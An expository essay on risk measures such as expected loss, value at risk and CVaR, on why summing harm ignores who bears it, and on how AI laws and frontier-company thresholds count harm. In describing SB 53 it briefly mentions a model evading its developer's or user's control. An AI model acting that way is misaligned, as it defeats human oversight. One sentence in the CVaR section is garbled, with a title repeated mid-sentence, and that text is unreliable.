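# Risk measures that ignore who bears the harm, and distribution-sensitive alternatives

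## Losses, probabilities and persons: the background

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold, and machine learning researchers use them to train systems that avoid rare but severe errors. When the loss is harm to people, a common procedure is to add up the harm to everyone affected and apply the risk measure to the total. Two policies, or two deployments of the same AI system, can then get the same number even though one spreads the harm over many people and the other puts all of it on one person. An evaluation is distribution-sensitive if its result depends on that difference.

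### Persons in rows, states in columns

A state of the world is one complete way things could turn out, and each state has a probability. *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens 2014) represents a policy with uncertain results as a table, called a prospect, with a row for each person affected and a column for each state. Each cell gives that person's well-being in that state.

Suppose three people ask a chatbot for medical advice. The invented figures below put death at 0 and full health at 10.

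| | Sound advice (probability 0.7) | Vague advice (0.2) | Wrong advice (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Person B | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Person C | 10 | 6 | 0 |

A person's expected well-being is the average of the values in their row, weighted by the probabilities of the states. For C it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.2. For A it is 9.1, and for B it is 9.5.

Each column gives the harm in one state only once a baseline for measuring harm is fixed. With full health as the baseline, total harm is 0 if the advice is sound, 6 if it is vague (2 for A and 4 for C) and 20 if it is wrong. The expected total is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.2.

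Working by rows gives the same total, since A expects to lose 0.9, B 0.5 and C 1.8, which add up to 3.2. As Bovens points out, simple algebra guarantees the match. It holds because both methods only add and average. A rule that does something else, such as taking square roots, can give different answers by rows and by columns.

The economist Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, uses the same kind of table and takes the probabilities to be the evaluator's best estimate, regardless of what the people in the rows believe.

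### From a list of losses to one number

The column totals leave a loss of 0 with probability 0.7, of 6 with probability 0.2 and of 20 with probability 0.1. Most risk measures in use depend only on such a list of losses and probabilities, a property mathematicians call law invariance. The most familiar is the expected loss. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) describe it as the usual way of aggregating losses in machine learning, and as neutral towards risk, since only the average counts. They study other risk measures as replacements.

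A longer list shows how the main alternatives work. Let ten states be equally likely, with total harms of

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 10 and 30.

The expected loss is 50 / 10 = 5. The 90% quantile is the smallest number for which the probability of a loss at or below it is at least 90%. Here it is 10, because nine of the ten outcomes are 10 or less and only eight are 4 or less. Value at risk at the 90% level is this quantile, 10. At the 80% level it is 4.

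Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in a chosen share of cases, taken from the worst end. The worst fifth of the list consists of the outcomes 10 and 30, so the CVaR for that share is 20. It is 30 for the worst tenth and 9.6 for the worst half. When the share includes every case, CVaR equals the expected loss.

The right-hand column of the next table shows what happens if the worst outcome is 300 instead of 30.

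| Measure | Worst outcome 30 | Worst outcome 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 32 |
| Value at risk, 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Value at risk, 90% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 20 | 155 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 30 | 300 |

Value at risk marks the threshold where the bad tail begins, but it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that threshold are, so it stays the same when they grow. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, list this among the measure's serious deficiencies because very large losses can go undetected.

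CVaR has a technical trap of its own. A common shortcut defines it as the average of all losses at or above value at risk. *Stabilized Maximum-Likelihood Iterative Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Structural CVaR*, a paper on structural engineering, *Stabilized Maximum-Likelihood Iterative Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Structural CVaR* (2026)

Conditional value at risk is sometimes defined as the average of the outcomes at or above the value at risk. This definition works for a continuous quantity, such as the response of a structure, but it fails on the list of ten outcomes. The 80% value at risk is 4, and the outcomes at or above 4 are 4, 10 and 30, which average 14.7. But those three make up 30% of the cases, and the measure should average only the worst 20%. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) attributes the failure to jumps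 in the distribution at the quantile.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that works for any distribution. It splits the outcome on the boundary and takes only as much of its probability as fits into the tail. For the worst 15% of the list, that means all of the outcome 30 and half of the outcome 10:

(0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.15 = 23.3.

They also show that this quantity, which they call expected shortfall, is the same thing as CVaR, which other writers define through a minimisation. Write L for the loss and α for the share of cases outside the tail. CVaR is then the smallest value that the expression

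η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α)

takes as η varies, where E stands for the expected value. With α = 0.8 on the list of ten, η = 0 gives 25 and η = 20 also gives 25, while any η from 4 to 10 gives the minimum, 20.

Treating discrete losses carefully matters in practice. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* observes that many models consist of a finite set of scenarios or a finite sample, so their loss distributions have jumps.

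### Why banks and insurers wanted one number

Value at risk grew out of capital requirements. In *History of Value-at-Risk*, Holton (2002) traces it to 1922, when the New York Stock Exchange required member firms to hold capital equal to 10% of certain assets. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission used past returns to set capital charges that would cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a troubled firm might suffer during the 30 days needed to wind it up. Holton regards this as a rudimentary value-at-risk measure, though the Commission did not use that name.

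Trading firms also wanted such a figure because, by the 1980s, each desk measured risk in a way that suited its own trades, and nobody could add the sensitivity of an oil position to that of a yen position. A probability distribution of losses in dollars made the positions comparable. In October 1994 the bank J.P. Morgan published its internal method, RiskMetrics, which became an industry benchmark, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001).

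Another, plainer reason for wanting one number is that a capital rule has to specify an amount of money. Föllmer and Weber define the risk of a financial position as the smallest sum that must be added to it to make it acceptable to a supervisor. The standard for acceptability is a separate choice, and different standards produce different risk measures. Regulators outside finance face similar decisions when they must approve or refuse something, or rank several options.

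In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a good risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. One is that the risk of two positions combined should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is coherent, but value at risk can violate this property. For example, if two loans default independently, each with a probability of 4%, each loan alone has a value at risk of zero at the 95% level. But the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, so the pair has a value at risk of one whole loan.

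Regulators now use both measures. EU law sets an insurer's capital requirement at the 99.5% value at risk over one year, according to EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. *Solvency Risks*, from the Austrian regulator FMA, explains this as the largest annual loss to expect on average once in 200 years. Bank supervisors moved from value at risk to expected shortfall after the financial crisis showed that banks held far too little capital against their trading books, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework*. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements now require banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall every day at the 97.5th percentile.

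### What to count as harm

A bank's losses are measured in money and fall on one balance sheet. Harm to people has no ready-made unit, and the choice of unit can determine the result before anyone applies a risk measure.

Bovens gives an example from food safety. Three people eat a raw food that may be contaminated. Each has a one-in-three chance of dying (well-being 0) and otherwise stays healthy (well-being 1). Regulation would remove the danger, but its drawbacks, including the lost pleasure of the raw food, would leave everyone with a well-being of 2/3. Regulation is clearly better if we count deaths, since it lowers the expected number from one to zero, but the two options tie if we count well-being, since the average expected well-being is 2/3 either way.

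Deaths are easy to define, but a count of deaths leaves out injury, illness and expense. Money covers many kinds of damage and adds up easily. But a $100 loss counts the same for a rich person and a poor one, even though it may cost the poor person a week's food. An error rate, the usual measure in machine learning, is easy to calculate but less closely tied to effects on people, since a misspelt name and a missed tumour can each count as one error. Fröhlich and Williamson make the related point that treating fairness as a matter of how losses fall on people requires a loss function that expresses the aspects relevant to fairness.

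Well-being is the most direct unit and the hardest to measure. Fleurbaey assumes that the numbers in his table are fully measurable and comparable between persons, and leaves open whether they stand for a subjective or an objective notion of advantage. Comparability matters because the total depends on the scale used for each person. If someone records C's well-being in the chatbot example on a scale from 0 to 100 and leaves A and B on the scale from 0 to 10, C's expected loss becomes 18 instead of 1.8. The expected total rises from 3.2 to 19.4, and almost all of it is C's, even though nothing in C's life has changed.

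Adding harms requires a common unit, so that a loss of one point means as much for A as for B. Saying who is worse off requires comparable levels, so that a 5 for A and a 5 for B describe equally good lives. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1935 that no empirical test could establish such comparisons between people's mental states. Counting deaths or dollars does not avoid the problem, because anyone who adds them up has decided to treat one person's death or dollar as equal to another's.

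### Impartiality and indifference to spread

Adding up harm with equal weights is morally appealing because nobody's harm counts for more on account of who they are. Economists express this impartiality as anonymity, the requirement that swapping two people's positions must not change the evaluation. A rule that counted harm to the mayor twice would violate this requirement.

A rule can satisfy anonymity, so that it makes no difference if people trade places, and still be sensitive to how harm is spread. Suppose two people have well-being levels of 16 and 4. The sum is 20, and it stays 20 if they trade places or if both have 10, so it is both impartial and indifferent to spread. Bovens uses a rule that averages the square roots of the levels and squares the result. For 16 and 4 it gives ((4 + 2) / 2)² = 9, whichever person has which level, and for 10 and 10 it gives 10. This rule is just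 as impartial as the sum, but it ranks the equal distribution higher.

Someone can object to an unequal spread of harm without asking for special treatment for anyone. Impartiality rules out favouring people by name, but many rules other than summing the harms do that too, so impartiality doesn't show that the sum is the right rule.

Under uncertainty, trading places means swapping whole rows of the table, so that A gets all of C's prospects and C gets all of A's. Swapping their entries in a single column is a different change. If A and C swap only their entries for the state where the chatbot's advice is wrong, total harm in that state is still 20, but A's expected well-being falls from 9.1 to 8.6 and C's rises from 8.2 to 8.7. This brings the three people's expectations closer together, and anonymity across whole rows does not determine whether that makes the prospect better.

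## What a risk figure for total harm leaves out

In the chatbot example, swapping two people's entries for a single state left total harm unchanged, so any risk measure applied to the total gives the same number before and after. Adding up the harms is enough to cause this. Law invariance, which finance has good reasons for wanting, then discards more information.

### Law invariance and the coherence axioms

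A loss L assigns a number to every state of the world. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, call a risk measure ρ law-invariant if, for any two losses L₁ and L₂,

P(L₁ ≤ x) = P(L₂ ≤ x) for every number x implies ρ(L₁) = ρ(L₂).

A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the cumulative distribution function of the loss, which gives P(L ≤ x) for every x (*Coherent estimation of risk measures*, 2025). If one insurer has a 2% chance of losing $10 million to a storm in Florida, and another has a 2% chance of losing $10 million to an earthquake in Tokyo, a law-invariant measure gives both the same capital requirement.

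Measures of this kind are attractive because, as Emmer and colleagues point out, they can be estimated from past losses without extra information such as stress scenarios. A bank with records of 500 daily losses can give each one a probability of 1/500 and apply the measure to the result. For a sample like this, *Coherent risk from finite models* (2026) defines law invariance to mean that reordering the observations does not change the measured risk. The bank can discard the dates and causes and keep only the amounts. In *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024) regard law invariance as the fundamental property that makes risk measures usable in practice, because it connects them to statistics.

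Law invariance is not one of the four coherence axioms that Artzner and colleagues proposed. Stated for losses, those are:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is at least as large as another in every state, its risk is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of 5 raises the risk by exactly 5.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling the loss in every state doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses combined is at most the sum of their separate risks.

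*Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance* (2020) lists law invariance as a fifth axiom and notes that expected loss satisfies all five. The other four don't imply it. A risk measure equal to the loss in one chosen scenario, such as a power grid failure, satisfies those four, but its value changes if the same loss moves to a different, equally likely scenario. Conversely, value at risk is law-invariant but not coherent.

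In the table of persons and states, a coherent measure can give extra weight to bad columns (states), but never to a row (a person). As Shen and colleagues explain, a coherent measure that meets a technical continuity condition equals the largest expected loss over some set of probability assignments to the states. For the CVaR of the worst 1% of cases, the set contains every assignment that multiplies the probability of any state by at most 100.

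Looking only at total loss makes sense for the problem the axioms came from. Emmer and colleagues write a portfolio's loss as the sum of the losses on its positions, L = L₁ + … + Lₘ. A bank has little reason to care which position lost the money, since every loss comes out of the same capital. Separate people and firms don't share capital in this way. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (2015) observes that adding up profits and losses across firms treats the financial system as a single diversified portfolio. It also considers a sum that includes only the losses, so that one firm's profits cannot offset another's losses.

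The same choice between a net total and a total of losses alone arises with people. If a system improves ten people's lives by 5 points each and makes an eleventh person's life 50 points worse, the net total is 0 and the total of losses is 50. Leaving out the gains keeps them from hiding the loss. But the total of losses would also be 50 if five people lost 10 points each, so it doesn't show how concentrated the loss is.

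### Four deployments with the same expected harm

Suppose there are four ways to deploy an AI system, each affecting the same 100 people. A person who escapes harm has a well-being of 100, and a person who suffers it has a well-being of 0. There are 100 equally likely states.

- In deployment A, one named person suffers the harm in every state.
- In deployment B, chance picks one victim from all 100 people, so each person is the victim in one state.
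- In deployment C, chance picks one victim from ten known people, so each of the ten is the victim in ten states.
- In deployment D, nobody suffers harm in 99 of the states, and everybody does in the remaining one.

Each table of persons and states has 10,000 cells, exactly 100 of which contain a zero. In A, the zeros fill a single row. In B, they can run down the diagonal, with one in every row and column. In C, they lie in ten rows, again with one in every column. In D, they fill a single column.

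| Deployment | Personal probability of harm | Number of victims | Expected number | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% for one person, 0 for 99 | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% for everyone | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10% for ten people, 0 for 90 | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1% for everyone | 0, or 100 with probability 1% | 1 | 100 |

The average risk per person is also 1% in all four deployments, so neither it nor the expected number of deaths distinguishes between them. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, names both as commonly used indicators that do not promote equity.

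CVaR at the 99% level is higher for D than for the others, because the worst 1% of cases is the one state in which everybody suffers. Value at risk at the same level is 0 for D, since there are no victims with probability 99%, and 1 for the others. An evaluator who relied on value at risk would therefore conclude that D is the safest.

No risk measure applied to the total can distinguish A, B and C, because the total is 1 in every state of all three. Any coherent measure gives each of them a risk of exactly 1. Positive homogeneity sets the risk of a zero loss at 0, and translation invariance adds 1 for a certain loss of 1.

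### Three losses of information

Adding up each column discards the information about who is harmed, so A, B and C all become the same list of 100 ones. Any risk measure applied to these totals therefore ties the three, even one that isn't law-invariant, such as the loss in one chosen scenario, which is 1 in each case.

Each total is still tied to a particular state, though. If an entry reads "a misread scan at the northern clinic, one victim", someone who knows which patients use that clinic could begin to work out each patient's probability of harm. They can't do this from the distribution of the total alone, because it combines that entry with others into "one victim, with probability 100%" and omits the clinic.

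Dropping the states also removes information about what else is happening when the harm occurs. Suppose a fault in a payment system has a 1% chance of lowering ten people's well-being by 20 points each. A law-invariant measure of the total loss gives the same figure whether the fault would occur on an ordinary day or during a flood that has already destroyed their homes, as long as the probability is the same.

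The flood matters because it lowers people's starting level, which a figure for losses leaves out. In deployments A to D everyone starts at 100, so the omission makes no difference. But a wrong decision about a benefit might take one person from 100 to 80 and another from 30 to 10. Each loss adds 20 to the total. An evaluator who thinks the second loss is worse needs to know the final levels as well as the change.

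For a bank, measuring losses instead of final wealth does no such damage. Emmer and colleagues note that Artzner and colleagues applied their measures to an investor's future net worth. If the bank starts with a known capital K and loses L, translation invariance gives

ρ(L − K) = ρ(L) − K,

so anyone who has the risk of the loss can recover the risk of the final position by subtracting K. With 100 people, the same subtraction brings back only their combined starting well-being. It cannot show whether the person who lost 20 points began at the top or near the bottom.

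It might seem that the solution is to report every person's probability of harm instead of the total. That discards different information. In B and D everyone has the same 1% risk, yet only D can produce 100 victims at once. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, illustrate the problem with an earthquake and three buildings. A planner can protect two buildings fully and leave the third to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of surviving. The unequal plan leads to exactly one collapse. Under the equal plan the expected number is also one, but the distribution depends on how the collapses are related:

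- If one collapse always rules out the others, the number can still be exactly one in every state.
- If the buildings fail independently, none collapses with probability 8/27 and all three do with probability 1/27.
- If they stand or fall together, all three collapse with probability 1/3.

Reporting both the personal probabilities and the distribution of the total would distinguish all four deployments, but it would not fully describe the table. Fishburn and Straffin studied when a society should be indifferent between two prospects that match in both respects. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) object in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* that this approach cannot account for concern about whether people die alone or together.

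Suppose A, B and C each face a 50% chance of death, and the number of deaths is equally likely to be one or two. In one arrangement that fits this description, either A dies alone or B and C die together. In another, each of the three single deaths and each of the three possible pairs has a probability of 1/6. A can only die alone in the first arrangement, while in the second anyone might die alone or with one of the others.

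### Why anonymity doesn't force the tie

Impartiality alone does not justify the tie between A, B and C. Law invariance and anonymity both require that some reordering make no difference, but with equally likely states, law invariance concerns swaps of whole columns, while anonymity concerns swaps of whole rows.

Law invariance and anonymity can each hold without the other. CVaR is law-invariant, but applying it to a total that counts the mayor's harm twice violates anonymity. If an evaluator instead reports the unweighted total in the one scenario where the power grid fails, everyone counts equally, but the measure isn't law-invariant.

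Turning A into B takes a more drastic reordering than either property allows. The zero in the first column stays where it is, the zero in the second column moves to the second person, and so on, with a different exchange of places in every state. The sum doesn't change because it is symmetric within each column. Blanchet and colleagues build symmetry into their model so that each individual has equal weight in the aggregate loss, and they give the sum as a natural example. Requiring symmetry separately in every state is stronger than requiring anonymity across whole rows. Someone can accept that it makes no difference which named person is the victim in A and still deny that A is as good as B.

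The choice of input variable for the risk measure therefore matters a great deal. In *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, Almen and Dentcheva (2025) distinguish two approaches to a system with several units. One can combine the units' losses in each state and then measure the risk of the result, or measure each unit's risk first and then combine those numbers. They favour the second approach where the units hold confidential data or where a fair allocation of risk between them matters, and they apply it to disaster relief across several areas.

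With people as the units, both approaches can be anonymous and use only law-invariant measures, and they still give very different results for A to D:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total, worst 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Highest personal probability of harm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average of everyone's own CVaR, worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| CVaR for a randomly drawn person, worst 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

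The highest probability of harm that any one person faces differs across A, B and C, but is the same for B and D. Comparing the options this way is an ex ante judgement because it is based on each person's prospects, whereas the CVaR of the total is calculated from the outcomes in each state.

Measuring each person's risk before averaging does not guarantee concern for the person who bears the most risk. In the third row, each person's CVaR is 1 if they have at least a 1% chance of harm, since harm then fills the worst 1% of their cases. Everyone meets that condition in B and D, ten people do in C, and only one does in A. Averaging these values makes A look best, even though one person in A is certain to be harmed. Because a 1% risk counts as much as a certainty, the average is lowest when the risk is concentrated on as few people as possible.

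The last row treats who the person is as part of the uncertainty. Each draw picks one of the 100 people and one of the 100 states. The chance that the person drawn is harmed in that state is 1% in every deployment, so even the catastrophe in D no longer shows up in the figure.

### Letting the assessment depend on a second variable

Two recent proposals relax law invariance. One, which Shen and colleagues call partial law invariance, starts from a set of events whose probabilities the evaluator trusts. Two losses that depend only on those events must have the same risk if they have the same distribution. Losses that depend on anything else can have the same distribution but different risks.

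Their motive is model uncertainty, doubt about whether the estimated probabilities are right. In their example, a firm has ample data on losses from property insurance but only a short history for a stock. The firm's model may give both losses the same distribution, but it would be unreasonable to insist that they are equally risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each loss is 100 with an estimated probability of 2%. The insurance data confirm the 2%, while for the stock anything from 1% to 5% is plausible. If the firm takes the largest expected loss over the plausible probabilities, it gets 2 for the insurance and 5 for the stock. A fully law-invariant measure would have to give both the same value because their estimated distributions are the same.

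Applying the condition to the distribution of harm over persons extends it beyond what Shen and colleagues had in mind. Under full law invariance, all four deployments tie on the loss to a randomly drawn person. One way to relax this is to require equal treatment only for losses that depend on the state alone, and so fall on everyone alike. Only D's losses are like that. An evaluator could then rank A, B and C differently from D and from one another, though the condition wouldn't determine the ranking.

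A factor risk measure includes the second variable more directly. *Factor risk measures* (Assa and Liu, 2024) defines it as a rule ρ(X, W) that takes a loss X and one or more factors W, such as the state of the economy, a shock to the financial system or the strength of an earthquake. The paper's version of law invariance requires only that the result be the same when the joint distribution of X and W is the same.

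Suppose the probability of a recession is 10%, and two loans each have a 5% chance of default overall. The first has a 32% chance of default in a recession and a 2% chance otherwise, while the second has a 5% chance in either case. If the loss on default is the same for both, an ordinary law-invariant measure gives them the same risk figure. A factor risk measure can distinguish them, for example by reporting the expected loss given a recession.

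Assa and Liu derive several forms that such a measure can take. One is a weighted average of conditional expectations,

ρ(X, W) = c₁E[X | W = w₁] + … + cₙE[X | W = wₙ],

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. They note that a rating measure used by the credit-rating agency Moody's has the same form. Another takes the CVaR of the loss for each value of the factor and reports the largest.

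The definition allows W to be the person who bears the harm, or the group that person belongs to, but this too is an extension, since the paper is about economic and natural factors. Let X again be the harm to a randomly drawn person, and let W be that person's identity. The conditional expectation E[X | W = i] is then person i's probability of harm. With equal weights, the average of these expectations is 0.01 for all four deployments, so including the factor does not by itself distinguish them. Unequal weights attached to particular people would violate anonymity. Reporting the largest conditional expectation avoids both problems and gives the second row of the last table.

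B and D still tie under every law-invariant factor measure of this kind, because the joint distribution of harm and identity is the same in both. Since W may have several components, the evaluator can add the number of victims in each state as another factor. That number is always 1 in B and either 0 or 100 in D, so a measure that includes it can separate them.

If W records only a person's group, the measure can miss how harm is concentrated within that group. Suppose the ten people at risk in C form one group, which includes the certain victim in A. The group's average probability of harm is 10% in both deployments, and everyone else's is zero. Fröhlich and Williamson note that the fair distribution of losses between subgroups can be described with the same mathematics as risk measures, but comparing groups here treats ten people with a 10% risk each as equivalent to one certain victim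 and nine people who are safe.

Accounting for any of these factors also requires more data. A monthly log of the number of victims is enough to estimate the distribution of the total. The log must also record who the victims were to estimate the joint distribution of harm and identity, or of harm and group.

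## What AI risk thresholds and AI laws count

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, publish thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. Several US states have also written thresholds into law. Most of these thresholds describe harm by its size, in deaths or money. Rules about particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, are more likely to require someone to find out which groups the system affects.

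### Attempts, successes and losses

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common scale for comparing the companies' thresholds for misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware. For pathway j, the expected harm in a year is

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm per success. The harm a model adds is the harm with AI minus the baseline harm without it, summed over all pathways:

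ΔE[H] = Σⱼ (E[Hⱼ with AI] − E[Hⱼ baseline]).

Anterola and colleagues' pathway for phishing and account takeover shows how this works. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen so that ten pathways together match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion).

- Without AI, there are 80 million attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000. The baseline harm is 80 million × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion.
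- A model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, open to the public, adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million. Of these, 12% succeed.
- The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion, from 1.92 million successful attacks.

Doing the same for all ten pathways gives an added harm of $67.9 billion a year.

The factor h is an average, so it hides how losses are divided among victims. A value of $10,000 per success could mean that every victim loses $10,000, or that nine in ten lose $1,000 and the tenth loses $91,000. The product also doesn't show whether the 1.92 million attacks hit that many different people or hit some people repeatedly. Adding up the pathways removes more detail. Business email fraud contributes $15 billion from 60,000 successes at $250,000 each, and the total doesn't distinguish those dollars from the dollars lost to phishing.

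An expected value also averages across possible outcomes. If a flaw in one popular service created a 1% chance of 192 million thefts in a single year, and no thefts otherwise, the expected harm would again be $19.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues report single values and leave simulating full loss distributions for later, so CVaR cannot be calculated for their total.

Subtracting the baseline is necessary to isolate the model's contribution, but the result, like any figure for losses, leaves out people's circumstances before the loss, such as whether they had already lost money to fraud twice.

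### Safeguards can change who is harmed

The calculation also accounts for how a company releases a model. It multiplies each pathway's added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and close to 0 if only the company's own staff can use the model. For a service restricted to vetted customers, Anterola and colleagues use 0.001 for low-skill attackers, who rarely get through identity checks, and 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate clients. They describe these multipliers as their own assumptions and give no source for them.

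Grouping their pathways by type of attack gives the following:

| Type of attack | Added harm, public access | Share | Added harm, vetted customers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion | 39% | $26 million | 8% |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion | 34% | $116 million | 37% |
| Ransomware and data theft against large enterprises | $18.0 billion | 27% | $162 million | 51% |
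| Attacks on hardened organisations, suppliers and infrastructure | $0.2 billion | under 1% | $12 million | 4% |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $316 million | |

On these assumptions, vetting helps every group of victims, but it helps phishing targets far more than it helps large enterprises. The total harm falls by more than 99%, but that figure doesn't show how each group's share of the harm has changed. With other multipliers, a safeguard might remove most of the harm to large companies and leave households nearly as exposed as before, and the total could fall just as much.

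The model also sets the benefits of defensive AI to zero, though Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that AI can improve spam filters and software repairs as well as attacks. If defence cancelled a quarter of the added harm from the first two types of attack, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion. The drop would be the same whether the protection reached everyone or only the customers of banks that could afford the best filters.

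### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by a number of victims and partly by an amount of money. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or
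- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

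New York's RAISE Act uses the same numbers and also requires the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on those two (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

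The casualty limb is anonymous, since every death counts once, whoever dies. It also depends only on total harm, with a threshold at 50 casualties. Suppose that the harm in the four deployments compared earlier is death and that the model's conduct is of a kind the law covers. A, B and C always have exactly one victim, so they can never pass the threshold. Deployment D can, because it has a 1% chance of killing all 100 people. The definition therefore singles out D, which has the worst tail, and treats the other three alike, as CVaR of the total does.

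Where to set the threshold is a political decision. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. An incident that killed 75 people would not have met that threshold, but it would meet the one in the enacted law.

The statutes require a single incident, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* measures expected annual harm, though both use $1 billion as a reference point. Anterola and colleagues caution that most of their total comes from many small attacks, none of them close to $1 billion. A model could add $19.2 billion a year in phishing losses even if no single theft exceeded $10,000. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so it's unclear whether a campaign that robs a million people with one piece of software counts as one incident or a million.

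### What a dollar threshold does to people with little money

Suppose a cyberattack empties the bank accounts of a million people who have $600 each. The loss is $600 million, below the $1 billion threshold, although many of the victims can no longer pay rent or buy food. Another attack takes $2 million from each of 1,000 large companies. That loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the companies may barely notice it in their annual accounts.

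Poor people have less money to lose, so more of them must be harmed before losses reach a threshold set in dollars. It takes almost 1.7 million victims losing an average of $600 to reach $1 billion, but fewer than 17,000 losing an average of $60,000. The casualty threshold doesn't have this problem, but it covers only death and serious injury, so hunger or eviction after a theft would count only if it led to one of those.

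Property in SB 53 can be tangible or intangible, so it could include money in an account. It is harder to see how it would cover a job that someone didn't get or a welfare payment that an automated system wrongly refused. Such losses are a common worry about using AI in decisions about individuals, and they tend to matter most to people with no savings.

### Company thresholds describe the attacker

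The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds contain no such figures in the wording Anterola and colleagues collected up to April 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological, chemical and similar weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic has one threshold for weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and a higher one for damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

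All three companies describe the people who cause the harm, but not the victims. OpenAI's "High" level refers to help for novices, Google DeepMind's to actors with low to medium resources, and Anthropic's lower threshold to people with basic technical backgrounds. In their own analysis of biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, from a novice to a state programme, but use the same target, "civilian population", for all of them.

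A practical reason for this is that a company can test whether its model helps a novice, but it can't know in advance whom the novice would attack. It is easier to anticipate who would suffer most from an epidemic, since age, crowded housing and access to hospitals all matter, but none of the quoted thresholds uses such information.

In practice, companies apply their thresholds to what a model can do, not to an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar minimum standard for cyberattacks, which would require extra safeguards once a model's rate of completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network is reliably above zero. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The expected-harm calculation explains why such a test matters, but the trigger would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a trigger based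 on the speed of AI progress, with no harm estimate.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability criteria use capability as a stand-in for risk and often neglect the surrounding conditions. The paper contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators state limits as probabilities of accidents or deaths. It also considers capability criteria a poor fit for risks to fundamental rights, which a test of the model's performance may not reveal. For example, a model can screen job applicants unfairly without being especially capable.

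### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a broader attempt to measure AI risk. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks for the following five years. They divided probability among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

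If organisations and governments merely continued their existing practices, these were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
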